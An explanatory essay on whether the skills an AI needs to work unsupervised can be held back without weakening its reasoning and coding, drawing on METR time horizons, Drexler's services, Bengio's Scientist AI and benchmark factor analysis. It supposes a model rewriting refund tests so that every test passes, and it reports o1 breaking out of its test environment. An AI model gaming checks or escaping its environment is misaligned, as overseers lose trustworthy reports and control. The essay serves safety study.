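# Skills AI Needs to Work Unsupervised and Abilities It Shares with Assistants: Can One Be Held Back Without the Other?

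## The two groups of skills and the question about them

The same language model often both answers programmers' questions and completes programming jobs alone. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Both roles require abilities such as reasoning and coding. Working alone also requires skills that a person would otherwise contribute, such as recovering from mistakes, persisting after a setback, judging whether the work is right and planning many steps ahead. Some people would like developers to hold those skills back because, as OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It is far from obvious that developers could do this without making the model worse at reasoning and coding.

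In *assistive use*, a person reviews each step or result of an AI system's work and decides what happens next. In *autonomous operation*, the system works on a task from start to finish without a person checking or correcting it along the way.

### One repair, done twice

Suppose a company's invoicing program comes with tests, short pieces of code that check whether its output is correct. One test issues an invoice on 31 January with a month to pay and checks that the due date is 28 February. The program returns 3 March, so the test fails.

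In assistive use, a developer pastes the failing test and the program's date function into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model replies that the function adds a month without changing the day, so 31 January becomes 31 February, which the computer's calendar converts to a date in March. It proposes a version that stops at the last day of a short month. So far the model has supplied reasoning and coding, and the developer has supplied nearly everything else. She knew which function to show it, she reads the proposal before using it, and she runs all the tests, although she asked about only one. The invoice test now passes, but two refund tests fail, because refunds use the same function and the company has promised anyone who buys on 31 January that they can return the goods until 3 March. She sees what happened, undoes the change and describes the problem to the model. Its second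 idea also fails. She asks again, gets a separate function for invoices, reads it, finds that every test passes and decides the job is done.

In autonomous operation she types one instruction, to fix the failing test, and goes home. A *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act, lets the model open files, edit them and run the tests, and feeds the results back to it. Nobody points out the date function or mentions refunds. The developer's share of the work now falls to the model:

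- *Long-horizon planning* means choosing early steps in view of their consequences many steps later. The model does well to look up what else uses the date function before changing it. (Carrying out steps that somebody has already decided is *execution*, a separate matter.)
- *Error recovery* means noticing that a step has gone wrong and getting the task back on course. The model has to connect the failing refund tests with its own edit, and undo the edit.
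- *Persistence* means continuing to apply effort to a task after setbacks or diminishing returns. The second idea fails, and no one is there to ask for a third.
- *Self-monitoring* means judging correctly whether one's work is right, on track, finished or beyond one's ability. The model could make every test pass by rewriting the refund tests to expect 28 February, and it needs to be able to tell that this is no repair.

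These four are the candidates for *autonomy-specific skills*, which are skills whose absence hurts autonomous operation much more than assistive use. Reasoning and coding are *shared abilities*, which both ways of working rely on. The example is a debugging job because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of the nonprofit's measurements of AI models, describes the typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

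Most of the models discussed here are *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering or acting. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Much of the training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software tests are a convenient way to score code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It describes the method as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

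### A working test

A skill is autonomy-specific to the extent that losing it lowers unsupervised success more than supervised success. Write *U* for the share of tasks that a model completes alone and *S* for the share that it completes with a person supervising, and write *U*₀ and *S*₀ for the same shares after the model has lost the skill. The quantity of interest is then

(*U* − *U*₀) − (*S* − *S*₀).

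Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 repairs alone and 90 with a developer. Without error recovery, it completes 25 alone and 85 with the developer. The losses are 35 and 5, a difference of 30, so error recovery counts as strongly autonomy-specific. If the model lost its coding ability instead, it might complete 5 alone and 30 with the developer. The losses would be 55 and 60, a difference of -5, so coding would count as shared.

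For the comparison to work, the developer's time must stay fixed, and the tasks must be ones the model can sometimes do alone. A developer with enough time can get almost any assistant to succeed, so *S* would hardly change whatever the model had lost. If *U* starts close to zero, it can't fall much further, so every skill will look shared.

### How the four skills sort

Persistence is the clearest example of a skill needed mainly for unsupervised work. OpenAI describes how earlier models would simply stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their environment. A user at the keyboard can restart the model with a short message, but if nobody is there, the task ends. However, persistence may be largely a *disposition*, a tendency to use an ability rather than the ability itself, in which case a model that lost it would lose little ability. An assistant may also need some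 persistence within a single answer, because a reasoning model working on one hard question has to keep going through a long chain of thought without prompting.

Error recovery consists of noticing a mistake and fixing it. An assistant can rely on a developer who runs the tests to notice the failures. But fixing them is debugging, which people ask assistants to do all the time. A model that could not work out why its edit had broken the refunds would be a poor assistant as well as a poor agent. Only noticing mistakes and the habit of going back to fix them seem specific to autonomous work.

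For long-horizon planning, the answer depends on the task. The developer can plan a fix for a date bug in her head. But if she asks how to move the whole company to a new database, she is asking for a plan, and a model that plans badly will give her a bad answer.

Self-monitoring is the least clear case of the four. An experienced developer catches a wrong answer however confidently the model presents it. A beginner may miss it, so a model that cannot tell its good work from its bad is nearly as risky under a beginner's supervision as it is unsupervised. The result of the working test for self-monitoring therefore depends on who supervises the model.

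A list of skills drawn up in advance may also simply be the wrong list. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, built theirs from failures. They gave models from late 2025 and before 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts, and the best model failed about 40 percent of them. The failures fell into five levels, from basic to advanced:

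1. Tool use. GPT-4o, looking for high-priority tickets, put "high" in the field for status when there was a field for priority.
2. Planning and goal formation. Two models searched the orders for a recalled product by typing its name where the database required an ID number, when they should have looked up the number first.
3. Adaptability. Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word, got no results and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the empty result odd and searched another way.
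4. Groundedness, or keeping hold of the facts of the situation. One model had the current date, in September 2025, in its instructions and searched for orders from August 2024.
5. Common-sense reasoning. GPT-5 did not classify a refund request as a return, although the customer had written that the package had shown up.

Adaptability is close to error recovery. Planning overlaps with long-horizon planning, although a three-step lookup is too short to count as long-horizon. Groundedness borders on self-monitoring, and tool use and common sense seem to be shared abilities. No level corresponds to persistence. The levels also overlap with one another. For example, Claude once searched for a customer under an email address it had made up, then recovered when the search failed, so adaptability compensated for a lapse in groundedness.

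The strongest models' failures are a bigger problem for the idea of two tidy groups. These models had largely mastered tool use and planning, and Ritchie and colleagues found that their main bottleneck was common-sense reasoning, so a shared ability was holding back autonomous operation on these tasks. The simulated shop also offers copilot tasks, in which a person does the job and asks for help with parts of it, but the study used only the fully autonomous ones. It therefore has a *U* but no *S*, and cannot show at which of its five levels a supervising person would have made up for the models' weaknesses.

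### Degrees of supervision

Supervision also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay in a Knight First Amendment Institute project on AI and democratic freedoms, distinguishes five roles for the user of an AI agent. Its running example is a request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The right-hand column below, which is not from the essay, applies the four skills to those roles.

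| User's role | What the user does | What the user still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Plans and drives the work; the agent suggests searches or code and acts only on request | All four skills |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Edits the agent's plan, takes some of the tasks, can take over at any time | Part of the planning; rescue when the agent goes in circles |
| Consultant (level 3) | Gives preferences and direction, can pause the agent but may be unable to take over | Corrections to the plan and to finished steps |
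| Approver (level 4) | Provides passwords, signs off on consequential actions, resolves what the agent cannot | Recovery from the worst failures |
| Observer (level 5) | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | None |

Assistive use covers the operator role and most of the collaborator role. Autonomous operation covers the observer role, and also the approver role whenever nothing goes wrong. At level 5, the agent shows persistence and error recovery when it meets an obstacle, either trying solutions until one works or changing its approach to avoid the obstacle.

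The essay's central claim is that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before every action, and a modest agent can have high autonomy on simple, well-defined jobs. This is surely right, but almost by definition, since the essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A developer can always add a rule that the agent must ask, but the rule doesn't change the underlying model. The essay's level 1 agent, for example, may well be capable of making a plan but leaves the planning to the user. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "autonomy" differently. They count it among seven capacities that make up agency, alongside planning and self-monitoring, and they regard agency as a core element of how AI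 systems can become more intelligent. If they are right, holding these capacities back would weaken the shared abilities too, though that is a matter for theoretical argument.

The essay also proposes a way to measure how much help an agent needs. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a set success rate, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject, and then becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches that rate. Running this procedure on a model with a given skill, and again on the same model without it, would come close to carrying out the working test.

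### What "underdeveloped" and "weakening" can mean

A skill may be underdeveloped because nobody trained it. For example, a model that was never trained to review its edits has no usable habit of doing so, and no instruction can elicit one.

The skill may instead be present but unused, as in the level 1 agent that could plan but does not. In that case, a changed instruction or a different product built on the same model may be enough for the skill to be used.

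Developers may instead leave the skill to outside software. For example, a harness could include a script that reverses any edit that makes a passing test fail. The system can then recover from bad edits even if the model never learns to. Anyone who tests agents encounters this because they test a model together with its harness. METR chooses a harness, which it calls a "scaffold", for each model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before measuring. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance likely comes more from code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses than from larger models.

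People who hope underdeveloped skills will keep AI safe usually need those skills to be untrained. If the model has a skill but doesn't use it, or a script supplies the skill, someone could make the system fully autonomous by changing a setting or doing some ordinary programming.

"Weakening" the shared abilities is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model scores lower on tests of reasoning or coding, or that it becomes less useful to a supervising person. Either can happen without the other. A model with no self-monitoring might solve as many set coding problems as before and still add an hour a day to a developer's work, because its right and wrong answers look alike and she has to check every line. Conversely, a few points lost on competition mathematics might make no difference to someone who repairs invoicing software. Anyone who reports that a model "lost nothing" when a skill was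 missing should say which of the two they measured.

### The time horizon, a measure of unsupervised success

The best-known measure of how models do alone is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success. In a simple form the curve is

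*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting an hour and a half to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

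METR's chart reached about sixteen hours in May 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and that the results at 80 percent are much less impressive. METR warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the figure reflects the limits of the task set as much as the model's ability. Lower estimates are also imprecise. Lee points out that METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. The models also designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered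 none of these useful.

Equal multiples on the chart can also represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a blogger (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

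METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most paid work, and they are scored automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of agents working on their own at 46 percent for the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. That is far lower than a sixteen-hour horizon might suggest, though the tasks and methods differ.

The time horizon gives only *U*. A model's horizon can grow because the model codes better, because it recovers better from its own mistakes, or both. METR publishes no matching figure for the same models on the same tasks with a person available to help.

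## Theoretical arguments that the two groups can or cannot separate

Several writers have argued about whether a developer could improve a model's reasoning and coding without giving it the skills for working alone. Most of them discuss "agency" rather than error recovery or persistence, so it isn't immediately clear which of the four skills each proposal would remove.

The simplest proposal is "tool AI", which Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and describes it to the user, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. If calculating and acting are separate steps in the program, a programmer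 can delete the second and keep the first.

Deleting the last step would remove the power to act but very little of the skill that acting well requires. Everything that makes the calculation good would remain, including planning, since choosing a route is planning. Error recovery would also partly remain. When a driver misses an exit, a navigation app finds a new route by answering the original question again from the car's current position. More elaborate proposals have the same problem.

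### Designs that leave agency out

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a large collection of AI services could provide everything people want from a general-purpose agent. His standard example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and stops. Extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, but none of that knowledge requires it to plan beyond the current text.

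The argument depends on four premises. Valuable work must divide into bounded tasks with definite ends. Learning must be separable from use, so that developers can gather experience from many copies of a system, train a new version centrally and release a stable product that does not keep learning. Drexler also expects training for quality and efficiency to remove whatever a task does not need, because other computation is wasted. Finally, people must keep making the large decisions. He accepts that the need for speed will push missile defence and financial trading towards direct AI control, but strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

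If all this holds, a developer can leave out persistence beyond the current task, planning for an open-ended future, and learning on the job. The developer can also leave out any tendency to push a plan through. Drexler's suggestion is to score an adviser on how well things would go *if* the client followed its advice, rather than on how well they go in fact. The expected result of an action, given that someone takes it, does not depend on how likely they are to take it, so an adviser scored this way gains nothing by manipulating the client. That removes a disposition and leaves the ability to plan intact. (He warns that competition may favour appealing advice over good advice anyway.)

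Drexler's account of engineering design is harder to reconcile with leaving skills out. One part of the system discusses with the client what to build, another turns the discussion into a technical specification, and a third repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. People compare the results before anyone builds anything. But when a candidate bridge collapses in simulation and the system rejects it and tries another, the system is recovering from an error. Drexler makes a related point against the idea that a single all-purpose agent would be simpler: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." Dividing the work among components doesn't remove the requirements either, because the system as a whole still checks, recovers and plans, even if no single component does all three.

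If training strips out whatever a task does not need, as the efficiency premise holds, it should also build in whatever the task does need. A ten-second translation needs no persistence, but a week-long software project with a setback every few hours needs a lot of it. Drexler's argument therefore supports separation only while developers keep the tasks short, so it is more about what to train models on than about the nature of intelligence.

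Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, separate understanding from acting. They describe three "pillars" of agency: affordances, the range of actions open to a system; goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence, knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most such cases. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only give probabilities.

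It would have two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that explain the observed data *D*, and weights each theory *T* by how well it fits and how simple it is, with the weight for simplicity falling exponentially as the theory gets longer. An *inference machine* then takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and averages over the theories:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*), summed over all theories *T*.

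Each question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer based on how it would affect the world. It also keeps nothing from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues consider this important because a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, and a system has to store that choice somewhere to pursue it.

A developer who built this system could leave out persistence and any habit of acting on plans. The system could still plan, because Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best. Self-monitoring would get stronger, since they want the system to learn how far to trust its own outputs. Their distinction between understanding and acting therefore divides the four skills. Persistence belongs to acting, self-monitoring and most of planning belong to understanding, and error recovery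 belongs partly to each.

They also concede that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The user, or a simple program, would ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. To prevent this, they propose a guardrail: another copy of the system estimates the probability that an answer will cause harm and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. The protection would then come almost entirely from controls on use rather than from any skill the model lacks. No one has yet shown that the design works at scale. The methods it depends on have so far handled only specialised theories short enough for a small neural network to write out.

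Bengio and colleagues also mention a more direct restriction, which is to limit how far ahead an AI can plan. But if planning is a kind of reasoning, it is hard to see how training could shorten the AI's plans without weakening its reasoning. A limit on how long the system may run would be much easier to impose, but it would be just as easy to remove.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as combining high levels of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at mental work). He proposes that developers build powerful tools that don't combine all three. A general and very intelligent assistant would then be acceptable if its autonomy, which for him includes long-range, flexible planning, stayed low.

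Aguirre's premise is that autonomy, generality and intelligence can vary separately, and his evidence is that they do in existing systems. Some systems are highly capable but narrow, others are general but need constant oversight, and others act independently within a small domain. These examples show that autonomy can be low at the levels of generality and intelligence reached by early 2025, but not that it can stay low as the other two rise. Aguirre's own table of AI types suggests some doubt that it can. The table lists general-purpose AI at the level of human experts as having "significant but limited autonomy", perhaps because doing what experts do includes working independently.

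### Choosing as part of thinking

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, the human partner went from choosing most of the moves to picking among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 was losing games through mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This argument explains why developers might not want to hold autonomy back, but it doesn't show whether they could.

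Gwern's other reason, which does bear on the question, is that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose what to compute, for how long, and which data to learn from, and that these choices are actions like any others. There is a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. Gwern attaches conditions to this, for instance that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even when the conditions are met, the proof compares only the best systems of each kind, and these could perform equally well.

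Gwern uses examples to show that the gap is large, and one of the clearest is choosing one's own data. Suppose a model must learn a courier's weight limit, which is between 0 and 100 kilograms, from examples of parcels the courier accepted or refused. If the examples arrive at random, the model needs about a hundred to find the limit to within a kilogram. If it can choose which parcel to ask about, it asks about 50 kilograms, then 25 or 75, and so on, and has the answer after seven questions. Reaching an error of ε on such toy problems takes about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones.

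Other examples concern choices during a computation. *Attention* lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, and *adaptive computation* lets it spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. Others concern action in an environment. A collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain any successful grips, so a system that only studies the collection has no example to learn from. A system that can move the arm according to its best guess, see what happens and try again will eventually learn to grip.

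Much of this is compatible with separating the two groups. Language models that only answer questions already use attention, so being able to choose where to look doesn't give a model the ability to work alone for a day. Training examples are chosen during training, so the finished model need not be able to choose them. This is Drexler's distinction between learning and use.

Learning by acting is the more serious challenge. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional strength. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained, and Gwern takes this as evidence for agency. Bengio and colleagues use the same program as evidence for world models, because the rules of Go fit on a page and the developers could use them to generate as many practice games as they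 liked. Both descriptions are accurate. AlphaGo did learn by choosing moves and seeing the results, but always inside a simulated game, and what it learned about rescuing a bad position was of no use outside Go. A language model that practises on thousands of simulated software jobs is different because the practice closely resembles the work, so skills learned in one should carry over to the other.

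Gwern also explains how a system might come to lack error recovery. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of how to recover from them, and a model trained only on such records behaves strangely in unfamiliar situations. A developer could presumably use this kind of training to make recovery poor on purpose. But an assistant's users also put it in unfamiliar situations, by asking odd questions and supplying broken code, so the same training would make it worse at helping them.

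*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The effect is plausible, because training that rewards solving problems also rewards persisting through obstacles. However, one example cannot show how strong the tendency is, or whether further training could remove it without reducing the model's ability to solve problems.

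### When the reasoning is itself a long task

The case against separation is sharper for reasoning models, because nobody intervenes while they write their chain of thought. If unsupervised work requires checking, backtracking and setting subgoals, then writing a chain of thought requires them too.

Even a small puzzle can require the skills an AI needs to work unsupervised. Suppose a user asks for the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, remainder 3 when divided by 5, and remainder 2 when divided by 7. A sensible first step is to find the smallest number that meets the conditions for 3 and 5, which is 8. But 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so the model goes back and adds 15, which leaves the remainders for 3 and 5 unchanged. The result, 23, meets all three conditions, so the model can stop. The user sees only "23", but producing it took planning,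 checking, recovering from a failed attempt and correctly judging that the work was done. A problem a hundred times as long would also take persistence.

A developer who trained these habits away would probably lose a good deal of reasoning ability. Scores reported by Aguirre suggest how large the loss might be. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 56 percent, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 percent, against about 70 percent for human experts. The models also differ in other ways, so longer thinking may not account for all of the gain. The training studies address whether training for reasoning produces backtracking.

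Defenders of separation can reply that recovering from an error inside a chain of thought is a different skill from recovering in the world. Abandoning a line of thought wastes only a little computing time, but an agent cannot unsend an email. The puzzle also contains everything the model needs to spot its mistake, whereas an agent often has to notice something odd in what comes back from outside. Several models in the simulated shop failed to do this when their search for a brand came back empty, though they could presumably have checked a sum. Files, prices and other people's plans may also have changed by the time an agent goes back to fix something, while the numbers in a calculation stay the same.

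Drexler's design service is an example of what a system with only the inner kind of recovery might look like. It could reject many bridge designs in simulation and still be unable to work out how to respond when a real bridge began to crack.

The reply is convincing for physical work and for anything irreversible, but much weaker for software, where agents have made the most progress. A coding agent reads its test results as text and can undo most of its edits. Once a harness has put "the refund tests now fail" into the model's context, working out what to do next is much like finding a mistake in one's own algebra. But the agent may still lack the tendency to run the tests, or to doubt a result that looks fine.

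### Step accuracy and the length of a task

Some simple mathematics shows how much recovery is worth. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If a single mistake ruins the task, the model succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. To find the longest task that it completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*). Calling this length *H*,

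*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

If a model gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99, it has an even chance (*s* = 0.5) of finishing a task of *H* ≈ 69 steps. Requiring 80 percent success cuts *H* to about 22. When errors are rare, *H* at 50 percent success is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles *H*.

The derivation assumes that every step is necessary, that all steps are equally difficult, that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next, and that no mistake is ever corrected. Real work violates all of these assumptions to some degree, and experiments on long tasks have found that error rates are not constant. Also, *H* counts steps, whereas METR's time horizon counts hours of human work, and there is no fixed conversion between the two.

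The last assumption is easy to relax. As an illustration, rather than a result from the literature, suppose that a share *c* of the errors gets caught and fully repaired. A step then ruins the task only if it goes wrong and the error escapes, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

The lengths below, in steps, are for a success rate of 50 percent.

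| Accuracy per step (*p*) | No errors repaired (*c* = 0) | Half repaired (*c* = 0.5) | Nine in ten repaired (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 138 | 693 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,386 | 6,931 |

This version of the formula leaves out the steps that repairs take. Including them makes little difference as long as repairs are quick. At 99 percent accuracy, a 693-step task involves about seven errors, so if the model repairs six of them at ten steps each, the task grows by less than a tenth. The formula also leaves out the chance that the model will "repair" something that was right, and this omission matters much more.

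In the formula, an error repaired by a person counts the same as one repaired by the model. A model that never catches its own errors but works beside a person who repairs nine in ten gets as far as a model that repairs nine in ten by itself. Supervision and self-recovery are therefore substitutes, and having one makes the other less valuable. On a 50-step task at 99 percent accuracy per step, a model working alone succeeds 95 percent of the time if it repairs nine errors in ten and 61 percent if it repairs none. If a person then catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, the success rates rise to 99.5 and 95 percent. Losing self-recovery thus lowers the success rate by about 35 percentage points without supervision and 4 with it, which is the kind of difference the working test requires of an autonomy-specific skill.

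The same calculation gives the same result for accuracy. If the model keeps its self-recovery but makes ten times as many errors per step, its success rate again falls from 95 to 61 percent alone and from 99.5 to 95 percent with the person. Coding ability would then look autonomy-specific too. But the formula treats all errors as equally easy for the person to repair. A developer can fix a careless slip in a minute, but if the model cannot write a function at all, she has to write it herself, and in a fixed amount of time she can do that for only a few functions.

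The formula also lets *p* and *c* vary independently, but whether they can is the point in dispute. Repairing a coding error takes coding ability, so a model with a higher *p* will usually have a higher *c* as well. Splitting *c* into the share of errors noticed and the share of noticed errors repaired makes the dispute more precise. Suppose a model with 99 percent accuracy can repair 90 percent of the errors it knows about but notices only 30 percent of them. Then *c* is 0.27, and the model can manage about 95 steps alone. If a person pointed out every error but gave no other help, *c* would rise to 0.9 and the length to 693 steps. Such a model would work well as an assistant but poorly as an agent, so if separation is possible at all, it is more likely to come from holding back the ability to notice errors than the ability to repair them. However, automatic tests could point out many of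 the same errors.

Better general accuracy lengthens the tasks a model can complete, even without any autonomy-specific skill. In the table, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent with no repairs gives 693 steps, the same as repairing nine errors in ten at 99 percent accuracy. This could also explain the lag in autonomy that Aguirre observed in March 2025. A model that gets nine steps in ten right may look impressive in conversation but have only about an even chance of completing seven steps in a row, even if it lacks no special skill for working alone. The effect of accuracy also limits what a developer could achieve by withholding error recovery while continuing to improve reasoning and coding. On these assumptions, a model that never repaired a mistake would reach the length that recovery would have given it once its error rate fell to a tenth of its earlier level.

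## What benchmark statistics say about separate abilities

Developers and outside testers have scored hundreds of models on dozens of *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks. If working alone takes skills of its own, some models should do noticeably better or worse at long unsupervised tasks than other models with similar reasoning and coding scores. Several statistical methods can find such patterns in a table of scores. Psychologists developed most of these methods to study human intelligence.

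### How to look for abilities in a table

Here are some invented scores for four models on three tests.

| Model | Algebra | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 25 | 10 |

The simplest method compares two columns at a time. A *rank correlation* is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Algebra and coding have a rank correlation of 1 here. B scores higher than A only in office work, so the office work test has a rank correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two.

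*Principal component analysis* uses all the columns at once. The analyst rescales the tests to have equal spread, then looks for the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. These weights are the first component. In the table, all three would be positive, and the totals would in effect measure overall quality. The analyst then repeats the search on the differences that remain to find the second component. Here it would weight office work positively and the other two tests negatively, and B would score highest. *Factor analysis* is similar but uses only the variation that several tests share.

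Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so analysts often run the procedure on random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than their random counterparts.

A large first component mostly reflects high correlations among the tests. If every pair among *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for a share (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance, so twelve tests that correlate at 0.79 should give about 81 percent. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with that average correlation and found that the first component accounted for 79 percent.

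*Item response theory* is designed for results on single tasks. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *β*, and the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* − *θ*)).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, and 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher. (METR's time horizon comes from a curve of the same shape, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.) To allow for two abilities, the analyst replaces the single ability *θ* with a weighted sum, *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂, in which the weights vary from task to task. If the second ability is real, the two-ability formula should better predict scores left out of the fitting.

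### One dimension dominates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared 15 benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics test therefore predicts its coding score nearly as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test.

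The spread of release dates inflates some of these figures, as Epoch AI points out. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models released six years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so time horizons will correlate with almost any measure that covers a similar period. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

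Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its listed weights are all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported faults in real software, has 0.23. Models that score higher on this component therefore tend to do better on both the science questions and the agentic coding test.

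The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights are for TheAgentCompany (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), and tasks in the factory-building game Factorio. Its negative weights are for a video test, a test of predicting where a falling ball will land, and FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics). The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. The five lowest are all from OpenAI.

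GPT-5 is among those five. A low score on the second component means that a model's agentic results are weak compared with its mathematics and vision, not that it is bad at agentic work, because the component leaves out differences in overall level. The component is also narrower than a general measure of working alone. Three of the four tests with large positive weights involve operating desktop or office software, and SWE-bench Verified is not among the main weights.

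### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. AI has sometimes looked contingent, as when AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless at everything else. It has also looked deep, as when models trained to predict text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

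Benchmark scores look much the same in a deep world and a contingent one, but the two differ in whether skills can be held back separately. In a deep world, a developer who builds a better reasoner also gets a better autonomous worker, whereas in a contingent world the developer can stop agentic training without losing anything else.

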